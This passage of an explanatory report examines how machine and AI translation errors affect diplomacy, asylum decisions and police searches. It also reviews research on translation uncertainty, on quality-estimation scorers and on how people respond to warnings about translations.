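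### Each side writes in its own language

Under the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that set up the hotline between Washington and Moscow, Washington sends its messages in English and Moscow sends its messages in Russian. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, each country gave the other four sets of teleprinters for its own alphabet, so there were Russian machines in the Pentagon and American ones in the Kremlin. A press caption from August 1963, reproduced by the Crypto Museum, explains that both languages were used to protect against translation errors.

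The rule makes the receiving government responsible for translation. That government gets the exact words its adversary chose and can ask a second linguist about any phrase that looks alarming. If the sender translated first, the receiver would have nothing to check the translation against. The American negotiators who never saw the Chinese text of the 1978 communiqué were in a similar position.

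Hotline messages were also written. Presidents had used the text link more than 15 times by 1990 but have since preferred phone calls, according to The Moscow Times (2013). On a call, an interpreter has seconds to choose a phrase, and the other leader may answer before anyone can question it.

### NATO and the European Union

There is little public information on how alliances and foreign ministries check machine translation. NATO plans to extend its AI translation beyond English and French, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. The department in charge concedes that AI can't handle the political or historical context of a text. That context is needed to judge how serious a warning is, so NATO's own account implies that its software is unsuited to that task.

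The institute's article says in one passage that the European Union is expanding its use of AI for press releases "without human supervision", and in another that it has chosen post-editing, in which human translators correct the machine's output. Both could be true of different documents, but the article doesn't explain which texts a human checks. A press release about fishing quotas can probably go unchecked, but a statement made during a military standoff should be checked, even if it is also issued as a press release.

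### Messages to the public

Leaders also address foreign publics directly, and X now translates their posts automatically. A leader's staff don't choose the English wording and may not know what it is until somebody complains, as happened when Grok inserted "anti-India campaigns" into Narendra Modi's greeting to the Maldives. Most foreign readers can't check the original as diplomats can. If the public is angry, a government finds it harder to back down, even when its own linguists have told it that the original contained no insult.

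Better translation won't always calm a crisis. When Beijing publishes harsh words in Chinese and milder ones in English, a foreigner with a translation app can now read the harsh version. A government that wants to sound tough at home and reasonable abroad can no longer count on the language barrier to keep foreigners from reading what it tells its own citizens. Bell describes the Great Translation Movement, a social media campaign that translates unpleasant Chinese political commentary for outsiders and has at times blurred the line between official statements and ordinary users' opinions.

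Civilians in a war zone have less time to check a translation than a foreign ministry does. If a warning tells people to leave a district by six o'clock, and the translation makes it sound like advice, some will stay. An error like the Hausa one that turned torrential rain into rain "in patches" would be dangerous in a flood warning. The people who most need the message may also speak a low-resource language, which software translates least reliably.

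Aid agencies and armies can reduce the risk by preparing a few standard messages and having native speakers check them, leaving only the place and time to fill in. American forces in Iraq carried a device called the Phraselator, which translated set phrases. The Foreign Policy Research Institute reports that in trials in Nepal the device got in the way of conversation because people missed the human contact. That matters less for an evacuation order than for a talk with a village elder, but frightened people will want to ask questions that set phrases don't cover, such as which road is open.

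## What does machine translation do to asylum claims?

Most people who ask for asylum have little evidence besides their own account of what happened to them. If they don't speak the language of the country where they apply, officials judge that account in translation. An official who compares two translated versions of the same story may find a contradiction that was introduced by the translation.

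### How officials decide a claim

Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, a refugee is somebody with a well-founded fear of persecution because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. Frank-Vitale, an anthropologist quoted in student reporting from Princeton University, says applicants must show both that people want to kill them and that they belong to a persecuted group. A translation that conveys the danger accurately can therefore still ruin the claim if it obscures that membership.

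Most asylum procedures combine a written application with an interview. In the United States, applicants fill in a 12-page form and attach further statements. An asylum officer or an immigration judge then asks them about the events they described and decides whether to believe them. A federal appeals court has remarked that asylum cases "turn on minutiae" (quoted in Becker 2026, *Deportation by Language*).

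Officials compare the versions of an applicant's story because people who invent one often lose track of its details. But truthful people also get details wrong, and two translators may choose different words for the same thing. An interpreter told Becker about a Guatemalan woman whose word for an injured body part was translated first as "heel" and later as "ankle". The judge disbelieved her and ordered her deported. Since 2005, American law has let judges disbelieve an applicant because of any inconsistency, even one that has little to do with the heart of the claim.

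An appeal doesn't always correct such an error. In Britain, the first appeal goes to a tribunal that hears the evidence again, so a witness can explain a bad translation in person. The American appeals board normally works from the English record and defers to the first judge on whether the applicant was believable, so it probably won't catch an error that nobody noticed at the first hearing.

### Where the software comes in

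Asylum applicants in the United States often use translation software because the application form has to be in English. According to the ACLU of Florida, immigration judges have ordered people returned to the countries they fled because they couldn't complete the form, even when no language help was available.

In 2023 Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, sent some asylum applicants a questionnaire with more than 50 questions to complete in English within 20 working days. It suggested "online translation tools" for people who had difficulty, and warned that it might treat a claim as withdrawn if the reply was late, according to a Guardian report summarised by Wang (2025) in *A Survey-Based Analysis About Consequential Risk of Errors and Ethical Complexities*. The questionnaire replaced an interview with an interpreter, so a machine translation could become the main account of an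 applicant's life.

Lawyers use translation apps too. Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, reported in 2023 that attorneys missed a crucial detail in a woman's account of domestic abuse because their app kept breaking down and they ran out of time. The detail was missed rather than mistranslated, but that could be just as damaging.

Officials also use machine translation to read applicants' documents and messages. A manual for US immigration officers, which journalists obtained in 2019, called pasting text into tools such as Google Translate "the most efficient approach" to checking refugees' social media. It acknowledged that the tools might occasionally mishandle dialect or colloquial language, and it let officers decide whether to request a human translator.

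Austrian authorities use DeepL, a translation service, for information about applicants' home countries, according to Verfassungsblog's *Navigating Technologies in Asylum Procedures in Austria* (2025). Aid organisations told its researchers that Austrian border guards and the EU border agency Frontex also use translation tools to talk with migrants. The government plans to use AI to analyse data from asylum seekers' phones, but private messages are full of dialect and slang, which software handles badly.

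It is much less clear how often any of this happens. Several large translation companies have contracts with US immigration agencies and advertise machine translation, but each agency decides whether to use it, according to Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023). A contract therefore doesn't show that software translated anyone's claim.

### The cases that Respond collected

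Most of the known cases come from Respond Crisis Translation, a network of more than 2,500 translators who work with migrants. Its translators see the original documents, which few outsiders can see. The organisation provides human translation and campaigns against the unsupervised use of translation software, so it has an interest in publicising the software's failures.

The strongest case involves a Pashto-speaking woman from Afghanistan. In interviews with US officials, she said she had gone through a particular event alone, but her written statement seemed to mention other people. A judge rejected her claim because the two accounts didn't match. In 2020 Uma Mirkhail, a Respond translator, compared the documents and found that a translation tool had changed "I" to "we". Mirkhail told this to Rest of World, which did not identify the tool or the person who used it.

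The report doesn't explain the error, but one possible cause is a written word shared by Afghanistan's two main languages. The word ما means "we" in Dari, but in Pashto it is a form of "I" used in many sentences about the past. Software that confused the two languages could turn one woman's experience into a group's, and every sentence would still make sense.

The case has since appeared in many places, including a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. These retellings add no evidence.

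Context reported the case of a Brazilian man, whom it calls Carlos, who fled gang activity and spent six months in immigration detention. He speaks Portuguese and cannot read or write, so he dictated his asylum application to a tablet with a translation app. According to Samara Zuza, the Respond translator who later worked with him, the app got his city and state wrong and reversed sentences, and the court received that version. Some of the mistakes may have come from speech recognition rather than translation.

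Zuza thinks the court rejected the first attempts to free Carlos because of these errors. He left detention in May 2020, after he and Zuza had begun working together. The timing fits Zuza's explanation, but Context doesn't report the court's reasons, so the errors might not have been the cause.

Context also mentions names translated as months of the year, without identifying an applicant. A machine could make this error with *Julio*, which is both a common Spanish name and the Spanish word for July. An attentive reader could catch the mistake in "I fled with July," but "July came to the house" is easier to mistake for a clumsy sentence about the date.

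In a fourth case, a woman described abuse by *mi jefe*, which some Spanish speakers use for their father. The software translated it literally as "my boss", and she was at first refused asylum, according to Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond’s language rights interventions*. Respond gives no court or date, so outsiders can't check the judge's reasoning.

Respond says its translators' work eventually won these cases. If a claim was refused and then granted after the translation was corrected, the error probably mattered, though the second attempt may also have had a better lawyer or new evidence. A refusal alone is much weaker evidence that a bad translation mattered. According to the data Becker cites, 58% of all asylum seekers in US immigration courts lost between 2000 and mid-2025, so many people with bad translations would have lost anyway.

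A much-quoted figure of 40% appears in two news reports. Respond's founder, Ariel Koren, told Context that one translator estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan cases he had worked on. Rest of World quotes Muhammed Yaseen, of Respond's Afghan team, as expecting at least 40% of decisions to be wrong if people relied on machines. These could be two versions of the same estimate. Neither should be used as an error rate, because the first is one person's impression and the second is a forecast.

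### What has happened since

The "I" and "we" case and Carlos's detention both happened in 2020 or earlier, before people could translate with ChatGPT. A newer system might have got the pronouns right. However, a British tribunal decision of 5 October 2026 shows that people now submit chatbot translations as evidence.

*AA v SOSHD* (Lee, 2026) describes a letter that an Egyptian witness wrote in support of a man who said he belonged to the Muslim Brotherhood. The letter ended with an offer to adapt the text to "a formal affidavit format" or "more neutral wording". The judge recognised this as a chatbot's message to its user and asked about it. The witness had first said that his daughter translated the letter. He now said that he had written it in Arabic and used ChatGPT to translate it, and that his daughter had compared the two versions.

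The judge criticised the applicant's solicitors for not noticing the sentence before they filed the letter. Nobody argued that the evidence deserved less weight because of the software, so the tribunal didn't have to decide that question. The Home Office objected that the witness claimed more about the man's political role than the man did himself. The letter called him one of the party's "distinguished" members. In Arabic, that could be a courtesy or a description of rank. A translator would need to know which, but there is no evidence that ChatGPT got this wrong.

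The Home Office also gives all its asylum caseworkers an AI tool that summarises interview transcripts, and has done so since April 2026, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by the campaign group Open Rights Group. The tool, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, doesn't translate, but many of the transcripts already contain an interpreter's English, and summarising them is another step at which a hesitant or ambiguous answer can be recorded as plain fact.

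In the pilot of the Home Office's AI tool for summarising asylum interviews, 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or incomplete, and the Home Office removed them. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 45 of 203 checked summaries (22%) failed after the full launch. If the 203 were a random sample, chance could explain a difference of about 6 percentage points, but the difference was 13, so the tool probably did worse than in the pilot. However, the Home Office hasn't published its marking form, and the checkers may have applied a stricter standard than in the pilot. Applicants can correct the interview record but never see the summary.

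Applicants also ask chatbots for advice. *Lost in AI mistranslation*, a 2025 study by Respond Crisis Translation, tested the answers. Eight of the organization's linguists made 655 evaluations of replies from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Sorani Kurdish. The study reports that answers were less accurate than in English, with the widest gaps in Pashto and Kurdish. One Farsi answer advised a political refugee to contact the Iranian embassy, which represents the government the person had fled. The study didn't test translations of asylum statements, and nobody seems to have published such a test.

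### Words for relatives, grief and rape

A word for a relative can decide an asylum claim because a family can count as a persecuted group. A woman whose father beats her may have a claim based on her place in the family. If the translation says that her boss beats her, an official may see a workplace crime unrelated to asylum. Yaseen told Rest of World that the tools he had tried could not translate some Dari dialect words for relatives. They also failed on military ranks, which a former soldier who served alongside American forces may need to prove what he did.

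A correct translation of a family word can still lose its connotation. The Pashto word *tarbur* means a cousin on the father's side, but it also suggests a rival, since such cousins often compete for the same land. When a man says his *tarbur* is looking for him, a Pashto speaker may suspect a feud, while an English reader who sees "my cousin is looking for me" may assume the cousin is worried about him.

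People also use their own culture's expressions for suffering, which psychologists call idioms of distress. In Dari, a grieving person may be *jigar khun*, literally "bloody-livered". An official who reads the literal translation might look for a medical record of a liver injury and become suspicious when there isn't one. Translating the phrase as "I was upset" would avoid that problem but make the grief sound minor. The Spanish word *nervios*, literally "nerves", can mean anything from worry to years of illness after violence, while "nerves" in English may mean only anxiety before an exam.

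Survivors of rape often avoid naming it. A Spanish speaker may say that a man *se aprovechó de mí*, "took advantage of me". The Arabic phrase *i'tada 'alayya*, "he assaulted me", can refer to any kind of assault, including a sexual one. If software translates the Arabic phrase as "he attacked me" in a woman's written statement, and months later she tells an asylum official that the man raped her, the official may conclude that she added the rape to strengthen her claim.

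Always choosing the sexual meaning would be no safer. If the man had beaten her, the translation would put a false accusation in her statement, and she would appear to withdraw it at the interview. The translator has to either ask her what she meant or use a word that leaves both meanings open, such as "assaulted", and add a note.

In none of the documented cases is the main error a mistranslated idiom of distress or euphemism for rape. This is weak evidence that such errors are rare, because someone could notice one only if they had both the original and the translation, and the applicant trusted them enough to discuss what happened.

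### One error in 200 sentences

Even a low error rate can make a material error, meaning one that could affect the decision, likely in a long statement. Suppose, for illustration, that software makes a material error in 1% of sentences and that the errors are independent. An applicant's 200-sentence statement would then have a 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, chance of containing no material errors, and so about an 87% chance of containing at least one.

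At one material error per 1,000 sentences, the chance falls to 18%. It falls to 5% only if the software makes no more than one such error in about 3,900 sentences. Measured error rates for idioms can't replace the invented 1% rate, because many of those errors would not affect a claim.

Translation errors are also not really independent, because software tends to repeat its mistakes. If material errors came in groups of four but still affected 1% of sentences on average, the chance that a statement contained any would be about 39% instead of 87%. Fewer applicants would have a problem, but each of them would have several errors consistent with one another. A reader would find it harder to dismiss a mistranslated "we" that appears throughout a statement than one that appears once.

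An official also has to notice a contradiction before it can count against the applicant. If one material error in ten contradicts something the applicant says elsewhere, the chance of at least one contradiction is 18% at the 1% rate. The other errors can still do harm, for example by making the persecution sound less serious.

### Wang's survey

Wang's survey consisted of Google searches for evidence of harm from machine translation in public services and for guidance on using it. In March 2024, a search for guidelines returned mostly translation companies' advice on choosing and using the tools. Wang repeated the search in May 2025 and still found a serious lack of guidance on responsible use.

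The search for harm found news reports from the United States, Britain and Australia. Some concern asylum. One case involved a Haitian Creole help page in CBP One, an app that the US border agency then required for asylum appointments. Much of the page was a string of letters without spaces. In *CBP One’s obscene language errors create more barriers for asylum seekers*, Respond Crisis Translation says it suspects machine translation, but missing spaces could also come from a formatting fault. Others concern health. For example, an Australian government message about Covid-19 told Chinese speakers, roughly, to "use your language supplied information".

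Wang's evidence shows that public bodies use these tools in serious matters and sometimes use them badly. It doesn't show how often the tools fail, because newspapers don't report successful translations. Wang also concludes that ordinary users are unaware of the risk, but that is hard to establish from news reports when the journalists didn't ask them.

Wang cites a better source on the use of machine translation, a 2024 survey by Vieira that asked people directly. At least 33% of 2,520 British public service professionals had used it at work. Workplace training had never mentioned it for 72%, while 15% said their employer recommended it. The survey covered public services in general, so the share among asylum officials could be higher or lower.

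### The rules in America, Britain and the European Union

The United States requires asylum applicants to fill out the form in English. Any foreign-language document they submit needs an English translation, and the translator has to certify that it is accurate and that they are competent to translate. A program can't sign that certificate, but a person could sign one for a program's output. An executive order from 2000 also required federal agencies to plan how people with little English could use their services, but Becker notes that President Trump rescinded it in March 2025.

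In Britain, *AA v SOSHD* did not settle how much weight judges should give AI translations. A ruling on that question would not have bound other judges anyway, because the case was heard at the first level of tribunal. The lesson for solicitors is to read the whole of a translated document before filing it.

European Union law gives asylum seekers a right to human translation in their personal interviews and some other settings. The use of translation tools is unregulated in the rest of the procedure, according to Verfassungsblog. An asylum seeker's written statement, which will be compared with the interview, can therefore be translated by machine.

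The EU's AI Act (European Union, 2024) does little to change this. It classes AI as high-risk if it helps authorities examine asylum applications or judge the reliability of evidence. Such systems have to meet extra requirements, including human oversight. But the Act exempts systems that perform only a "preparatory task", and an explanatory passage in it, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the translation of "initial documents" as an example. The stated reason is that the output of a preparatory system poses very little risk to the assessment that follows.

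That reasoning is hard to accept for asylum. In the Pashto case, the assessment went wrong because of the translation of an initial document.

The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management*, an official page of examples, extends the exemption to systems that translate interview transcripts. A system that introduces elements "not contained in the applicant's statements" doesn't qualify. A mistranslation introduces such elements, but the Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, so an accidental error probably wouldn't change a translation system's status.

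The Commission also treats software as high-risk if it compares an applicant's statements for credibility problems. A translation tool that changed "I" to "we" could create a contradiction that this software would then find, yet the tool could be exempt. Software that uses phone data to check an applicant's route or contacts for an eligibility decision is also high-risk, but software that extracts all the location data without selecting any of it may be exempt.

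Under Article 6 of the Act, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. A company that relies on the exemption must document why and register the system.

Even systems that clearly count as high-risk do not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect six days earlier, postponed them. The Commission had proposed December 2027 as the latest date for the group of systems that includes asylum tools.

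### A nearly correct question

In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a criminal case rather than an asylum claim, the federal district court in Kansas looked closely at a translation that was almost right. A state trooper had used Google Translate to ask a driver for permission to search his car.

The trooper typed his questions into a laptop, and the driver read the Spanish on the screen. "Can I search the car" probably came out as *¿Puedo buscar el auto?* Spanish speakers normally use *registrar*, not *buscar*, for searching a car. Google Translate translated the Spanish sentence back into English as "Can I find the car".

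The driver answered, "Ah, okay. Yeah...yeah. Go. Yes." But the police had kept no record of the translated questions, so the court could not be sure what he was agreeing to. A professional interpreter who watched the video counted nine times when he said he didn't understand.

Prosecutors had to prove that his consent was "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given", and the court found that they had not. The court could reach that finding without deciding that the translation was wrong, because a Spanish speaker might have understood the question differently and this driver was visibly confused.

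The prosecutors also argued that the trooper had relied on Google Translate in good faith. They said somebody who speaks no Spanish can't check a human interpreter either. The court accepted that an officer might reasonably use the software to ask for a name or a destination, but not to get consent to a search that would otherwise be illegal, especially when better options were available. The trooper had admitted that a live interpreter would be more reliable.

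Other courts have weighed similar translations differently. In 2017, a Texas court accepted a search after an officer said *¿Puedo buscar?* The officer had also asked in English and pointed to the car, and the driver opened the trunk, which suggested that he understood. In 2021, an appeals court upheld the decision to exclude the evidence in the Pennsylvania case with the bear and the suitcase, rpstranslations reports. In another case, a judge was not satisfied even with *registrar*, because the prosecutors had offered no evidence that it meant "to search".

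In all these cases the government had to prove that the driver consented, so doubt about the translation helped the driver. An asylum applicant normally has to prove their own claim, so the same doubt can count against them. The Afghan woman had to find someone who could read her original statement and show that she had written "I".

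## Can a translation tool tell its user when it is unsure?

If the tool that changed "I" to "we" had marked the pronoun as doubtful, somebody might have checked the Afghan woman's Pashto before a judge compared her two accounts. Researchers know several ways to make translation software produce such warnings. Most detect output that is improbable or unstable, so they can miss a mistranslated idiom, which is often neither.

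### Two kinds of doubt

The woman's own sentence was probably clear, but the software lacked knowledge that any reader of Pashto could have used to correct the pronoun. The earlier Russian sentence about withdrawal from occupied territories is different, because even a perfect translator can't tell from it alone whether the withdrawal covers all the territories.

Researchers call uncertainty epistemic when it comes from gaps in a model's knowledge, and aleatoric when it comes from ambiguity or noise in the text. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model trained mainly on English, which may have a lot of epistemic uncertainty in a low-resource language. Developers can reduce this uncertainty by training the model on more text in that language, but more training text will not resolve an ambiguity in the source, such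 as what the writer of the Russian sentence meant.

A translation tool may be unsure because it doesn't know an expression or because the source text is ambiguous, and the user needs to know which. A linguist who knows the expression can quickly resolve the first problem. If the text is ambiguous, the linguist can only report both readings, and somebody has to ask the author or keep both readings open. A user can't tell from a label such as "60% confident" which of these steps to take.

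### Word probabilities and calibration

A translation model gives every word a probability as it writes, so a tool could highlight the improbable ones, but this wouldn't reliably show where the model is unsure of the meaning. A word can also be improbable because there are many good ways to say the same thing. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) warns that word probabilities mix these two causes, and that they also can't separate epistemic uncertainty (from gaps in what the model has learned) from aleatoric uncertainty (from ambiguity in the data itself).

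In the earlier invented example, "The minister drowned the fish" was more probable than the correct "The minister dodged the question", so a tool that displayed probabilities would give the wrong translation the higher confidence.

The probability that a translation tool assigns to a sentence also falls as the sentence gets longer. If each of 20 words has a probability of 95%, the whole sentence has a probability of only 36%. Developers can use the average probability per word instead, but that hides a single improbable word. With 19 words at 99% and one at 10%, the average (a geometric mean) is still 88%, and the improbable word could be the one that turns a warning into a threat.

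A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the tool is right. In another invented example, a tool puts 95% confidence on each of 1,000 phrases and gets 950 of them right, so it is perfectly calibrated overall. But 50 of the phrases are idioms, and it gets only 30 of those right. Its accuracy is then 60% on idioms and about 97% on everything else, so the 95% figure would badly mislead anyone looking at an idiom.

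*Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* (2025) uses "calibration" in a looser sense. It measures how closely a model's probabilities for different translations follow quality scores from a separate program, then trains the model to give higher probabilities to translations with higher scores. This helps only as far as the scores reflect how good the translations are.

Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021), in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, built a program that highlighted doubtful words. It judged each word by its probability, the probabilities of its neighbours, the average probability for the sentence and the word's length. On the strongest of their English-to-Czech systems, it classified 77% of words correctly but scored 0.14 for finding the bad ones, where 1 is perfect. Most of the words were fine, so it could classify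 most of them correctly without finding many errors. The researchers suspected that probabilities contain too little information about serious errors such as wrong names and numbers.

### Fifty translations of one sentence

A tool can also translate a sentence many times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and check whether the meaning changes. To calculate a measure called semantic entropy, a program groups the translations by meaning instead of wording. If pᵢ is the share of translations in group i, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

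The entropy is 0 if all the translations have the same meaning. With natural logarithms, it is 0.33 if they split 90 to 10 between two meanings, and 0.69 if they split evenly. "Dodged the question" and "clouded the issue" now count as the same answer, so differences in wording alone no longer raise the entropy.

Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, tried this on ambiguous Chinese. The phrase 保护主人的猫 can mean "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat". Several versions of Alibaba's Qwen each translated it 50 times, both before and after instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. The percentages don't always add up to 100 because some translations were poor or had another meaning.

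| Model | "The cat that protects its owner" | "Protect the owner's cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before tuning | 36% | 46% |
| Qwen3-8B after tuning | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B before tuning | 4% | 86% |
| Qwen3-14B after tuning | 0% | 100% |

The untuned 8B model's output reflected the ambiguity well. After tuning, it gave one reading all 50 times, while a larger model from the same family gave the other reading all 50 times. Chatbots and translation apps normally run tuned models, so a user of either model would have seen a translation that never varied.

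Tuning does not remove the signal completely. On the main set of test sentences, the tuned models' average entropy was between 0.31 and 0.50 for ambiguous sentences and between 0.24 and 0.38 for clear ones. The gap is small, so a warning set to catch most ambiguous sentences would probably go off for many clear ones too. The test sentences were also very short and lacked the context that would resolve some of the ambiguity in a real document.

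Comparing the two tuned models would have exposed the problem with the cat at once. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes research that treats disagreement between models as a sign of missing knowledge, including in machine translation. But the models disagreed about the cat because the phrase is ambiguous, so disagreement alone doesn't show whether the models lack knowledge or the source is unclear. Agreement is also weak evidence that a translation is right if the models learned from similar text. For example, any two systems trained on ordinary Chinese would probably have agreed on "Diaoyu" in NHK's subtitles.

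### Scorers that prefer the wrong translation

A developer can have a second program check a translation instead of examining the model that produced it. Quality estimation programs score a translation against the source text alone, so they can be used when no correct translation is available for comparison. Some are dedicated programs trained on human ratings, such as the COMET and MetricX families. Others are general language models that a developer prompts to give a score from 0 to 100.

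Marmonier and colleagues tested whether these scorers recognise a well-translated idiom. They put together 163 sets, each with an English sentence, a literal translation and an idiomatic one. Spanish had 38 sets, French 20, and Arabic, Chinese, Greek, Italian, Japanese, Russian and Turkish 15 each. For "That name doesn't ring a bell", the literal Spanish translation, *Ese nombre no toca una campana*, refers to an actual bell, while the idiomatic one, *Ese nombre no me suena*, is what a Spanish speaker would say. The researchers also joined sentences into longer texts, for a total of 10,963 items, and ran eleven dedicated scorers and ten language models on them.

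They summarised the results as a preference ratio, the mean score of the literal translations divided by the mean score of the idiomatic ones. MetricX scores count errors, so lower is better, and for those the researchers inverted the ratio. A hypothetical scorer that gave the literal translations 82 on average and the idiomatic ones 75 would have a ratio of 82 ÷ 75, or 1.09. A ratio above 1 shows a literality bias, a tendency to rate a word-for-word rendering of an idiom above a correct one.

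Such a bias can make checking worse than no checking. Suppose an agency sends every translation scoring below 80 to a linguist. With those invented scores, it would typically release the literal translation unchecked and have the linguist check the correct one.

| Scorer | Arabic | Greek | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wmt22-cometkiwi | 1.23 | 1.45 | 1.23 | 1.07 |
| MetricX-23, largest version | 1.03 | 1.32 | 1.15 | 0.88 |
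| MetricX-24, largest version | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 1.04 | 1.18 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

The older scorer wmt22-cometkiwi rated the literal translations better in all nine languages. Only Google's Gemma-4-31B and the two larger versions of MetricX-24 rated the idiomatic ones better in all nine, and the smaller of those two MetricX versions did so only narrowly in French, with a ratio of 0.98. The smallest Qwen model hardly distinguished between good and bad translations, so its ratios were close to 1 almost everywhere.

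A harder test used three-sentence texts in which none, one, two or all three of the idioms were translated literally. The scorers ranked the four versions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance, Gemma-4-31B reached 0.95 in Arabic and the largest MetricX-24 only 0.36. So even a scorer that scores a fully idiomatic text higher may fail to detect one bad idiom in an otherwise good text, which is the more likely case with current translation systems.

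Marmonier and colleagues think larger scorers do better because, like larger translation models, they can store more expressions. If so, a scorer may fail on some of the same idioms as the system it is meant to check.

The ratios are averages and can hide individual failures. For example, if the literal translations of two idioms score 90 and 20, and both idiomatic translations score 80, the ratio is 0.69. That looks excellent, but the scorer wrongly rated the literal translation higher for one of the two idioms. The items are also less varied than their large number suggests, because the longer texts in most languages recombine the same 15 sentences.

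English was the only source language, so the results don't directly cover a Chinese speech or an Arabic phone call translated into English. The researchers tested only models that anyone can download, and the strongest closed models might do better. But the results broadly agree with what Yang and colleagues found for Chinese idioms translated into English. In that study, human ratings of whole translations had a correlation of only 0.09 to 0.15 with scores from programs that worked without a reference translation.

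### Why back-translation can reassure falsely

People who can't read a translation often have software translate it back into the source language, a check called back-translation. In the Kansas case, it exposed a problem when the trooper's Spanish question came back as "Can I find the car". But when the text contains an idiom, back-translation can hide a problem.

If the software translates "That name doesn't ring a bell" literally, the Spanish still mentions a bell, which confuses the Spanish reader. But a literal translation back into English will probably reproduce the original sentence, so the writer concludes that the Spanish is right. The correct Spanish might come back as "That name doesn't sound familiar to me". A writer who checks for matching words would then trust the bad translation more than the good one.

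*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) describes a general weakness of back-translation, which is that it combines the errors of two translations. Translating the text back into the original language can correct an error in the first translation and so hide it, or introduce a new error that makes a good translation look wrong.

Back-translation is also useful mainly to the person sending a message. A judge reading an English version of a Pashto statement gains nothing from seeing it translated back into Pashto.

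### Alternatives and questions

A tool can signal uncertainty by offering more than one translation, as Google's app has done for some idioms since February 2026. An analyst who saw "the minister drowned the fish" beside "the minister dodged the question" would know to check the phrase. The tool should offer alternatives that differ in meaning, because "dodged the question" beside "avoided the question" would not help. This requires a model that can produce such alternatives, and the tuned Qwen models never produced the other reading when asked 50 times about the cat.

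A user could ask a language model whether a sentence is ambiguous. Mo and colleagues tried this with twelve models. Many did about as well as guessing when they had to answer with a single word. Most gave more balanced answers when they reasoned first, but reasoning could also lead to a wrong answer. One Chinese phrase can mean either "all the damaged machinery" or "completely damaged machinery". Qwen3-32B listed both readings, decided that the second was less natural, and answered that the phrase was not ambiguous.

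A model that can recognise an ambiguity may still not mention it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models questions such as "Who was the president?", which has no single answer without a country and a year. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked only the question itself, the models nearly always answered it, and even the one that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. Supplying relevant documents made clarifying questions rarer still.

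Those models are from 2025 or earlier, and they were answering questions, not translating. But the newer models that had to translate recipes into the language of the "aggressor" also mostly picked a language without asking. Su and Cardie suspect this comes from training, because human raters tend to reward a direct answer. If they are right, developers could change the behaviour by rewarding models that point out an ambiguity.

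A clarifying question also helps only if someone can answer it. An asylum applicant can explain whether "he attacked me" refers to rape. But an analyst with an intercepted phone call can't ask the caller, and a foreign ministry that asks an adversary what a phrase meant may get another ambiguous answer. In those cases, a note giving both readings would be more useful.

### What people do with warnings

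A warning helps only if it leads to better decisions. Researchers have tested the effect of warnings with web forms, health advice and reading exercises, but not with threats or diplomatic notes. Their results are therefore better evidence of how people react to warnings than of how many political errors the warnings would catch.

In the 2021 experiment, Zouhar and colleagues had English speakers write requests, such as a special request to a hotel, and send them in Czech or Estonian. The participants could reword their English until they were satisfied. Those who saw only a back-translation rated their confidence at 4.15 out of 5, while those who saw only highlighted problem words rated it at 2.84. Yet the translations were of nearly the same quality. Native speakers of the target languages rated those made with back-translation at 4.24 and those made with highlights at 4.13.

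Mehandru and colleagues tested 65 doctors, none of whom could read Chinese, on instructions for patients leaving an emergency department. For each of 28 sentences, the doctors had to decide whether to hand over Google Translate's Chinese version. Thirty of them saw a label based on a quality estimation score, which might indicate that the meaning was consistent with the source, and the other 35 saw a back-translation. The researchers scored each decision by whether it was right and how confident the doctor was. Only the labels improved this score overall.

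The result was the opposite for dangerous errors. When the software mistranslated an instruction to start two antibiotics, 94% of the doctors with a back-translation rightly withheld the translation, compared with 53% of those with a label. For a sentence about draining a knee, the figures were 91% and 37%. The scorer labelled two of the nine harmful translations as consistent with the source. The doctors were still more confident about using the labels at work, rating them 2.6 out of 5, compared with 1.6 for Google Translate with back-translation.

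Doctors with back-translations did worse than the others on the good translations, so part of the effect may have come from a general suspicion that made them withhold more. That would be a reasonable tradeoff for avoiding a wrong dose. Such suspicion would also be consistent with the finding that back-translation made the hotel guests more confident, because the researchers chose many of the medical sentences for being hard to translate, while the guests could keep rewording theirs until the English back-translation looked right.

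Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared four aids for judging translations. They asked 73 English speakers who knew little Spanish whether translated Covid-19 advice was safe to give a neighbour. Half of the 20 translations were safe. One group saw a table of questions about the text, with answers from the original and the back-translation side by side.

| Aid | Right decisions | Changed from right to wrong |
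|---|---|---|
| Table of questions and answers | 77% | 8% |
| Back-translation | 72% | 7% |
| Explanation by a language model | 69% | 13% |
| Highlighted errors | 65% | 10% |

Highlights were the only aid that brought no significant improvement, perhaps because they marked Spanish words that the participants couldn't read. Participants found the explanations as helpful as the question table, but the explanations led them to abandon correct decisions more often than any other aid did. Even with the aids, bad translations were generally harder to spot than good ones, although the researchers had planted the errors and some aids were designed to reveal that kind of error.

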